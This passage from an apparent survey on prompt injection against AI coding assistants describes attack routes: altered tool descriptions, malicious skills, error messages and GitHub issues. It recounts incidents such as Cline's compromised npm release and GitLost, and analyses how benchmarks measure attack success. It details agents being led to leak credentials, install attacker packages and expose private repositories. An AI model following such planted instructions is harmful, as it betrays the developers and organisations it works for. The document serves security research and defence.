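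The exception for trusted servers leaves a large gap because a server can change after a user approves it. Microsoft (2026) warns in its guidance on securing AI agents that a changed description can redirect an agent as effectively as a changed system prompt. In its example, an analyst's agent uses an approved tool, makes a query the analyst may make, and contacts a server the company has already allowed. Each step looks legitimate by itself, so a control that checks steps one at a time is likely to pass all of them.

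Invariant Labs, a security company, showed that a tool description could make an assistant hand over a user's cloud credentials. One proposed defense is to sign each tool's definition and pin its version, which would keep it from changing unnoticed after approval. Maloyan and Namiot support this but point out that a signature identifies who published a tool without showing that the tool is harmless.

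Connecting a server also lets text from every other route reach more resources. A GitHub server often holds a token that covers several repositories, and according to Maloyan and Namiot it doesn't require confirmation each time the assistant reads a file in them. A comment in a public project could then influence an assistant that has access to private ones.

### Skills and plugins

The model is supposed to follow a skill because the user chose to install it, so teaching the model to separate instructions from data offers little protection if the publisher is malicious. The user depends on whoever reviewed the skill, if anyone did. Maloyan and Namiot compared the skill and extension formats of four platforms. Only GitHub Copilot had a marketplace review, which they call cursory.

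They also found that the permissions for Claude Code skills are too broad. A skill can list the tools it uses, such as those for reading files or running commands, but not the particular files or commands. A skill that needs to read one folder therefore has permission to read everything the assistant can.

Review protects developers only if they install the version that was reviewed. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how assistants install plugins, which are packages that can contain both skills and ordinary code. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that marketplaces pin a plugin to one reviewed version, but the assistants never checked that the installed files matched it. An attacker could have used this flaw to run code on a developer's machine without any action by the developer. It affected Claude Code, Codex,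 GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, and The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* described it as an immediate risk to businesses.

Like the configuration-file flaw Liu and colleagues described, Plugin4Shell isn't strictly prompt injection. But the same gap would let altered skill text through, and the model would then follow instructions no reviewer had seen.

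### Output from running code

Test results, build logs and error messages have no formal authority, but much of the assistant's job is reacting to them. If a test fails because a dependency is missing, and the error names the command that installs it, most users would want the assistant to run that command. The program's developers can write such text, and so can the developers of anything it depends on. Members of the public may also be able to, if the program prints data that users have submitted.

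*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated the risk in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The assistant hit an error and followed the fix suggested in the error message, which gave the researchers control of the machine with the developer's access. The repository contained no malicious code because the harmful code came from elsewhere during setup. The developer's terminal showed only routine messages.

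Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, which is debatable because the error message pointed to the project's documented setup step, and a programmer following the README by hand would have run the same command. The assistant arguably did what the user wanted, and the user was wrong to trust the project. But the assistant reduced how much the user saw, since it read the instructions, met the error and ran the fix without anyone looking at the script. To address this, Hall and Engelbrecht propose that an assistant should show what it will execute before running a setup command, including any scripts the command calls and anything those scripts download.

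### Pipelines that nobody watches

Many projects run assistants automatically. Teams use GitHub Actions, for example, to have an assistant label bug reports or review code whenever someone opens an issue or proposes a change. The text of the issue goes into the model's prompt, and the model acts on it with no user present to notice anything odd. Each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner. According to Microsoft's (2026) report on Anthropic's integration with GitHub Actions, a runner may hold the repository's contents, a GitHub access token, cloud credentials, keys to other services, and tokens for publishing software packages.

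Teams can restrict these permissions, but the defaults are broad. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company, notes that Claude's GitHub integration uses the token from Anthropic's GitHub app unless a team specifies another. The company describes that token's permissions as powerful, and as a risk wherever the job processes untrusted input. On a public project, an outsider can also read the job's configuration and see which tools the assistant has.

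Microsoft found that Anthropic had isolated Claude Code's shell commands from the runner's secrets, but that the tool for reading files ran outside that isolation. In a lab test, text in a GitHub issue or comment could lead the assistant to expose the project's Anthropic API key, and potentially other credentials. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version that blocks the tool from reading the sensitive system files.

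The same Microsoft report recommended the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents in such pipelines, as a protection against leaked secrets. A month later, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on that system. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that someone with no credentials could open a public issue and cause an agent to post data from private repositories as a public comment. The attack required an agent with read access across the whole organisation, so the damage depended partly on how a team had configured the agent.

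### From demonstrations to harm

Most of these cases are demonstrations. Cross reports no confirmed use of GitLost against a real target, but Microsoft saw injection attempts in public repositories that used assistants from several vendors. One attempt targeted a copy of a large documentation project, whose assistant could read files and propose changes. The planted issue got the assistant to prepare a change that, if merged, would have stolen the login sessions of the documentation site's visitors. Microsoft believes the person responsible was testing the method on the copy before trying it elsewhere.

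The small number of known victims is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that skilled attackers may succeed without anyone disclosing it. A company that finds a stolen key in use may also be unable to tell that an assistant leaked it.

The clearest case that reached users involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added a job in December 2025 that had Claude sort incoming GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The job had only read access to the code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published nightly releases. Someone who gained control of the sorting job could use the cache to reach the release job and its publishing credentials.

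The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published the report on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish a tampered version, which stayed available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines without their consent.

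Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the theft to an issue an unknown person opened on 28 January, apparently after finding Khan's tests in a public repository. If this is correct, the job's removal on 9 February came too late, and only cancelling the right token would have prevented the release. The reconstruction is persuasive but incomplete. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive, but not all the files the attack had used. He judges the evidence consistent with a security researcher's demonstration, partly because the tampered version contained no malware.

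LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises a post by the company Grith, reports about 4,000 downloads. The headline equates downloads with machines, but download counts usually include automated builds and repeat installations, so probably fewer than 4,000 developers were affected.

Cline describes the impact as low and says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Grith's post describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access, which makes Cline's assessment look too generous. Whoever held the token could just as easily have published something harmful. Cline's editor extensions and source code were not affected. The company has since removed the issue-sorting job, stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific commit and workflow run.

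## How injection tests count success and failure

Known incidents like the one at Cline are too few and too poorly recorded to show how often injections succeed. Researchers therefore plant injections themselves, so they know the intended result and can watch what the assistant does. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Two teams can correctly report very different rates for the same assistant, because the rate depends on choices that they rarely state alongside it.

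The marigold comment from the login bug example could be used as a small test with few changes. The test needs a legitimate task (fixing the bug), inserted text (the comment), an attacker's goal (the word in the summary), a sandbox and a scoring rule. The obvious rule, searching the summary for "marigold", could wrongly record a successful attack, because a careful assistant might tell the user that it found a comment asking for the word and ignored it. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) scores some of its tests with "witness words", chosen to appear almost always if the model follows the injection and almost never otherwise. The second condition is hard to meet when a good assistant ought to report what it found.

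### CodeIPI's three measures

*CodeIPI*, a test in the Inspect Evals collection hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, applies this design to coding assistants. It has 45 samples, each with a bug to fix. Of these, 35 contain an injection in an issue description, a code comment, a README or a configuration file, and the other ten are clean. The injections are meant to make the assistant leak secret data, run a command, or leave a lasting change in the project's setup. The assistant works in a container with no network connection.

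To detect leaks, the designers plant canaries, made-up secrets whose only purpose is to be recognisable if they turn up in the wrong place. Each injected command carries a unique marker, which the scoring program looks for in the assistant's tool calls. To detect lasting changes, the program takes a digital fingerprint of every file before the run and checks afterwards for new or altered setup files.

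The injection resistance rate is the share of the 35 injected samples in which the assistant did not comply, or 100% minus the attack success rate. The task completion rate is the share of all 45 samples in which the assistant fixed the bug. The false positive rate is the share of the ten clean samples in which the assistant refused to work. The combined score is the share of all samples in which the assistant both resisted any injection and finished the task. The first two rows of this table describe imaginary assistants, and the last two give results from April 2026 for two old OpenAI models.

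| Assistant | Injection resistance | Task completion | False positives | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixes every bug and obeys every injection | 0% | 100% | 0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 62.2% |

An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect resistance rate but is useless. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same resistance rate, but GPT-4o fixed far more bugs. The false positive rate counts only refusals, so it misses other failures. GPT-4o mini refused none of the clean tasks but failed more than half of the full set.

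These samples are small. Each model resisted 30 of 35 injections, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 94%. Zero refusals in ten clean tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%. The published runs also included a prompt warning the model about injections, but users can run the tests without it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier benchmark of office work such as email, banking and travel booking, scores security and usefulness together. It pairs each user task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, which turns 97 tasks and 27 goals into 629 test cases. It reports the share of tasks completed with no attack present (benign utility), the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. By contrast, CodeIPI's completion rate combines runs with and without an injection, so it can't show whether an injection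 distracted the assistant from its work.

Papers differ on how AgentDojo measures task completion under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if there were no harmful side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases, describes the same measure simply as success on the user's task and notes that the user and the attacker can both succeed in one run. An assistant that fixed a login bug but also leaked a key would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

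### Reading, attempting and completing

Suppose that in 100 test runs, an assistant reads the planted text in 80, takes some step towards the attacker's goal in 20, and requests the harmful action in 12. The sandbox blocks eight of those requests, so four take effect. The attack success rate could be 4%, 12% or 20%, depending on whether researchers count completed actions, requests, or any step towards the goal. The 20% becomes 25% if they leave out the runs in which the assistant never read the text.

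Published tests differ on whether an attempted attack counts as a success. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) counts a success only if the harmful consequence occurs. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) counts a dangerous operation once the agent has submitted it, even if something then blocks it. CodeIPI also has to count attempted leaks, because its container has no network through which data could leave. *LivePI* (2026) judges separately whether the agent followed the injected instructions or took concrete steps towards them, and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The presence of the injected text in the record is not enough for either.

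Counting the injected actions a model attempts, including those that were blocked, is the better way to measure the model, since the barrier that stopped an action in the test may not exist on a user's machine. Completed attacks are a better measure of a whole product, including its permission checks. One product's attempts are not comparable with another's completed attacks.

A low attack success rate can also result from something other than resistance. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default system prompt, but the researchers saw in the records that the model often put off financial actions when details were missing, so they switched to a prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to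 carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

Sometimes the agent can complete its task without reading the injection. One task in WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, was to post a comment on an issue saying that work was under way. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent could do this without opening the description that held the injection, and replaces the task with one that depends on the description's content. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the planted text. That is reasonable for measuring resistance, but the resulting rate no longer measures how often harm occurs across all runs.

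Badly placed injections also distort the usefulness score. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, even if it resisted the injection.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports a rate that covers only runs in which the assistant finished the user's task. This is useful because users are less likely to notice an attack when the work looks fine. However, counting only these runs can leave a very small sample. Claude Code with the model MiniMax-M2.7 reached 100% in one risk category based on three cases.

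The route an injection takes can change how often it succeeds, even when everything else stays the same. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text in either a tool's output or its description and tested 13 models on AgentDojo tasks. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through the description, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% through tool output and 6.8% through the description. A test that uses only one of these routes can't show which model is safer in general.

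### Programs and models as judges

A program applies the same rule every time, but it can check only what its author anticipated. CodeIPI's file check could count a legitimate change to a project's dependency list as obedience to an injection. On 14 April 2026, after the results were published, the maintainers changed its leak check to look for canaries in tool results as well. Earlier runs may have missed leaks that appeared only there, which would make the published resistance rates somewhat too high. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on yes-or-no program checks, and criticises these checks as coarse.

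A language model acting as a judge can read the whole record of a run and recognise outcomes that nobody listed in advance. CodeIPI uses one only to decide whether the assistant explicitly flagged the injection, which an assistant can word in many ways. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool a judge that reads it.

The choice of scoring method can decide a test's result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one type of jailbreak on 150 combinations of request and model. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a model judge that also considered the answer's content counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 responses from one of the three models and found that 31 just translated the request without answering it. The phrase search therefore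 greatly overcounted successes in that sample, but this doesn't prove that the model judge was right.

Model judges can agree well with people. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compared a majority vote of model judges with hand labels on 100 records. The vote matched the labels 98% of the time on whether an agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it. But accuracy alone is not enough to show that a judge is reliable, because if attacks succeed in only five of 100 records, a judge that always answers "no" is also 95% accurate.

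What matters is how often the judge flags a harmless run (its false positive rate) and how often it misses a successful attack (its false negative rate). If both are 5% and attacks really succeed 1% of the time, the judge will report

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%.

About five in six of those reported successes would be mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on examples that people have also labelled, then using them to correct the result. Here, that means subtracting the false positive rate from the reported success rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 1%. When successful attacks are rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can change the corrected result substantially. Estimating that rate at 4% when it was 5% would give a success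 rate of 2.1%, about twice the true figure.

A judge may also make different errors on different models. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers need to justify using one set of labelled examples to correct several models' scores, and when two models are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

### More than one attempt

An attacker can often try again, for instance by opening another issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

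1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an assistant resists 99% of injection attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent, just as an assistant's lapses in following rules tend to cluster. If an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, its average success rate is 1%, and the share of scenarios with at least one success remains 1% after 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). This covers cases between that extreme and equal chances for every request. If the average is 1% but most requests have nearly no chance of success and a few have a much higher chance (parameters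 0.1 and 9.9), about 22% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attempts to make an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% when each attack had 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Some tasks were much harder to make the agent carry out than others, and repeated attempts raised the success rate less for those.

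Differences between scenarios can only make the formula's estimate too high, but an attacker who learns from each failure can make it too low, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore recommends fixing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting results both per attempt and cumulatively.

It is safer to measure repeated attempts than to extrapolate from a single one. Researchers can run a scenario n times, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k runs would include at least one:

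1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 5 successes in 25 runs, a selection of five includes a success 71% of the time. Putting the measured 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that the simpler method is biased even for a single scenario, whereas this one is not. It still assumes that the runs of that scenario are independent, and k can't exceed n.

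A test's success rate can depend on how its results are averaged. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes the success rate over all attempts from the average of each scenario's rate. If one scenario fails in all of 90 attempts and another succeeds in all of 10, the success rate is 10% over attempts but 50% over scenarios. To show consistency, *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, runs each attack three times and gives separate figures for attacks that succeeded at least once, at least twice and every time.

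Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of recording at least one success in 25 attempts even when no attack works.

### What zero successes prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the attack success rate is zero. The upper bound on that rate, p, is usually set at the value where n failed attacks in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n for large n, so after 300 independent trials without a success, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly reports that ruling out a 1% rate at that standard takes 299 trials without a success.

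But 300 runs are often 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If an assistant always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Repeats usually add some information, though. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 trials, and the bound is about 5.3%. When there are no successes, this is only an approximation, and researchers can't estimate ρ from the test's own results.

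Different scenarios can overlap too. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 97 tasks and 27 attack goals, so a model that is immune to one goal may pass dozens of cases for the same reason. Attempts in very large tests can also overlap. A public competition that CAISI helped analyse drew more than 250,000 attack attempts from a little over 400 people, or about 600 each, and many of one person's attempts were probably variations on the same idea.

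Few studies report this uncertainty. *DefenseComposer* (2026) does, noting that zero successes in 40 runs leaves an upper bound of 8.8%. (The calculation above gives 7.2% because *DefenseComposer* uses a slightly different interval.) For a developer whose assistant reads thousands of untrusted files a day, even a 1% bound allows many successful attacks if the files are hostile.

This kind of test can barely measure rare failures. Kaur compares a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts with one that fails half as often. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to pass all 520 prompts, so a perfect score is hardly evidence of which model was tested.

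### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An injection test's results apply only to attacks like the ones it includes. A fixed test uses attacks written beforehand, while an adaptive test lets the attacker adjust them to the model or defence being tested. Researchers can repeat a fixed test exactly, so it is good for comparing versions of an assistant or checking that an update has not made it easier to attack. It is poor evidence of how the assistant would withstand a determined attacker, who will change text that stops working. Developers can also train a model on published attacks, and its score may then improve more than its resistance to new ones.

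In CAISI's tests on AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the benchmark's tasks to develop new attacks against the same unchanged model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Its success on those tasks shows that the attackers had found a weakness in the model and had not merely tuned their text to particular cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates in the original evaluations had been near zero for the majority of those defences.

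Kaur's analysis helps explain why so many clean results were weak evidence of safety. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model. If an old attack no longer works on any model, even a thousand failures provide no evidence. In Kaur's made-up example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure of that attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed test that distinguishes a model failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

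Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the result depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. *Cortex* counts a whole sequence of adjustments as one trial with a set budget, which at least avoids counting one attacker's repeated attempts as hundreds of independent failures and one success. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, also counted how many submissions each team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a model that screened messages. Both averages are only a rough guide to effort, because they exclude teams that never succeeded and the spread was huge. They still show a difference between the two defences that would be lost if the test recorded only whether anyone succeeded.

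## What research benchmarks on coding assistants have found

Published success rates for attacks on coding assistants vary widely, even when the underlying model is the same. In one 2026 benchmark, an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's request 73.6% of the time. In another 2026 paper, attacks on that model succeeded 1% of the time or less on AgentDojo, an older test built around office work. Both results could be correct because the attacks and tasks were different. The main benchmarks rely almost entirely on fixed attacks, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often than those attacks did.

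### Instructions in a rule file

The best-known early result is the 84% figure from AIShellJack, a testing framework that Liu, Zhao and colleagues described in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). They planted 314 malicious instructions, one at a time, in rule files for five open-source projects. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rule file.

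The researchers set both editors to approve every command automatically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and whichever model Cursor's automatic mode selected in mid-2025. Each test ran once, with a three-minute limit.

When Cursor chose the model, attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. In a later article, Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacks worked at similar rates in every project, which understates the 17-point gap. They also compared Cursor and Copilot on one TypeScript project. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8% and 41.1%. The model was the same in each comparison, so the software around it must have made a difference.

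The well-known 84% figure is the highest of nine results, and it includes attacks that only partly worked. The scoring program counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a command that served the attacker's purpose, even if the command did not complete the attack. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program was right 99.1% of the time, but that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share applied to the 84.1% result, about 75% of the attacks in that project fully worked.

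An assistant is supposed to follow its rule file, and here the user had explicitly told it to. The test is therefore more about whether an assistant will refuse a harmful instruction from a trusted source than whether it can tell who gave the instruction. In a smaller experiment with 20 attacks, changing the user's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding under each of five requests, including some that did not mention the rule file. Changing how the planted text was framed mattered far more, with between 0 and 19 attacks succeeding against the same assistant.

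### Six bug reports in 696 versions

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, July 2026) reported that coding assistants carried out 66.5% of malicious requests delivered through GitHub issues and material attached to them. The benchmark tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Malicious requests in bug reports should be easier to resist than those in rule files, because an assistant has less reason to trust bug reports.

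According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, assistants took the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs. The runs tested 696 malicious issues on six pairings of assistant and model. But the researchers generated all 696 from six real issues in two Python projects, and they used the same developer request in every run.

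Success rates depended heavily on the attacker's goal. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post that shares the paper's name, reports that assistants installed the attacker's package in 96.6% of runs and weakened their own security settings or rule files in 84.7%. They left behind a script that would run again later in 59.8%, and ran a program designed to overload the computer in 24.9%. Installing a package is a normal part of fixing a bug, which makes the first rate less surprising. An assistant that installs the attacker's package has failed to check whether it is trustworthy, and busy developers also skip this check.

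Rewording the planted text, moving it, translating it, putting it in capitals and shrinking the font all had negligible effect on the results. (Two posts on the same blog disagree on whether the translation was into French or Mandarin.) If such changes make no difference, the 696 issues behave like a much smaller number of distinct attacks, so the 4,176 runs estimate the true rate less precisely than their number suggests.

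The rates by delivery route raise a similar doubt. Injections succeeded exactly 72.2% of the time through each of issue text, comments, PDFs, websites and code comments, and 16.7% of the time through text attached to an image. Those percentages match 13 in 18 and 3 in 18, so each rate may be based on only a few runs.

It is unclear how many models were tested with each assistant. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), the blog's earlier post, gives rates of 84.8% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% with GPT-5.4, and 41.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The later post lists two models for each assistant, but the averages it reports for the three assistants would then produce an overall rate of 62.3%. They produce 66.5% if Cursor ran three models, Codex Desktop two, and Claude Code one. In that case, Claude Code's low rate comes from a single model and isn't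 evidence that Anthropic's software is safer than anyone else's.

Singh and colleagues found that the models, rather than the software around them, did almost all of the blocking. The later post attributes 82.9% of the 1,400 blocked runs to explicit refusals and the rest to the model distrusting the source. No sandbox or approval step stopped any of them. Approval prompts may still be useful, because they block an attack only if someone is there to say no, and a study with thousands of automated runs probably had nobody doing that.

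### What the developer asks for

The task a developer chooses can matter as much as the text an attacker writes. To measure this, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), described in *Beyond the Payload*. They took 20 real repositories in four programming languages and planted code that would send a secret to an outside server. They hid the code either directly in a test or configuration file, or deeper in the project with a line that called it.

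The study used four tasks, four wordings of the request and three sets of rules for the assistant. It tried each combination on 20 repositories with two forms of the attack, for a total of 1,920 runs. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 and let it do everything without approval. An attack counted as successful only if a dummy server received the secret, which is a much stricter test than AIShellJack's.

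The secret left the machine in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the assistant to run the tests, 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The abstract reports a difference of up to 4.5 times, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%.

How much of this counts as prompt injection is debatable. The planted material was code that ran whenever the infected tests or setup scripts ran, so the model did not have to read or obey it. In the installation runs without extra rules, Codex read the infected file 86.4% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 26.4% of those cases. It succeeded in 29.6% of all these installation runs, which implies that it worked in about half of the twenty or so in which Codex never opened the file. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have leaked the secret. CIPR mainly measures whether an assistant inspects unfamiliar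 code before running it.

A language model read the record of each run and noted whether the assistant had raised an alert, meaning that it had flagged the code as suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it. Without extra rules, Codex raised an alert in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only runs in which Codex had read the infected file (35.7% against 11.3%). They suggest that an assistant treats a configuration file as something to inspect and a test as something to run. In one matched pair of runs on the same project, Codex spotted a suspicious installation step and avoided it, but read an infected test file without comment and kept rerunning the tests.

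Security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, made alerts more common without clearly reducing successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues explain that the alert often came after the code had run, when it could help with the clean-up but the secret had already leaked.

The wording of the request had a weaker effect, and the evidence for it is shaky. The researchers collected real prompts from social media, sorted them into 15 styles and tried them on part of the benchmark. They then kept the three that had differed most from a plain request, which makes the main results more likely to include chance differences. Even so, the overall effect of wording only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Very terse requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%.

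The paper gives two incompatible reasons for this. One passage says that a terse request makes the assistant explore more and find the planted code, and another says that it makes the assistant do less. A case study supports the second explanation. Given a terse request, Codex made 37 tool calls instead of 52, ran two test commands instead of six, and never reached the infected tests. This isn't a reason for developers to write vague prompts.

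*Beyond the Payload* also compares other assistants, without extra rules. For the test-running task, the average success rate across the four wordings was 44.7% for Codex with GPT-5.4, 41.9% for Codex with GPT-5.5, and 12.2% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. OpenCode, an open-source assistant, averaged 15.4% with GPT-5.4, about a third of Codex's rate with the same model. OpenCode may have been more careful, or it may have got fewer of the test suites to run.

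### Text that appears while programs run

A coding assistant might trust text that appears when it runs something more than text already in a file, since an error message looks like a result of its own work. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues set out to test this in *INFUSE* (October 2026), with a benchmark of 40 tasks and 56 attacks. The benchmark separates text planted in files, settings and repository data from text that arrives in program output, logs and error messages.

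The design would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds, but the paper doesn't report separate success rates for them. In one of the cases it describes, GPT-4o mini was supposed to remove insecure cryptography from a project, but a false notice in the output of its first command led it to copy cloud credentials into a project file before it returned to the task.

*CARI* (2026), another October study, focuses on feedback from running programs. Attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4 mini, even with a general warning that such feedback might be unsafe. These results show that program output can be an effective route for attacks, but not whether the same text would have been less effective in a file.

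INFUSE reports lower overall attack success rates. Nguyen and colleagues ran 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple research assistant that issues one shell command at a time inside a container. In 26,220 runs without any added defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a model judge and 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete traces. By the judge's count, success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

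The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, should not count as evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short and the programs found traces of success in 11.4% of them. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. The judge counted 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs, so in at least 20% of runs the attack succeeded and the user would have received finished work with no obvious sign of trouble.

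The judge, GPT-4o mini, made a lot of mistakes. On 219 records that people had also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 in which they thought the attack had worked. This suggests the 19.6% is too low, but the sample deliberately included many hard cases. A majority vote of three judge models agreed with people much more closely, and on a larger sample it gave a slightly lower rate than GPT-4o mini alone (17.6% against 19.5%), so GPT-4o mini's errors may roughly cancel out.

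Attack success varied more by task than these averages suggest, from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical writing task. The ten tasks labelled as bug fixes all fell between 6.9% and 14.8%, while one that involved setting up dependencies reached 47.9%. CIPR also found bug fixing the safest of its tasks, although its attacks worked quite differently. A benchmark of mostly bug fixes will probably make assistants look safer than one of setup work.

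### From a research assistant to a product

Results from Mini-SWE-Agent may not apply to commercial assistants. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replaying 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, using the same model in Claude Code or Codex CLI (the terminal version of Codex). Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The attacks succeeded in 8 of 50 replays in Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 and 7 of 25 in Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5.

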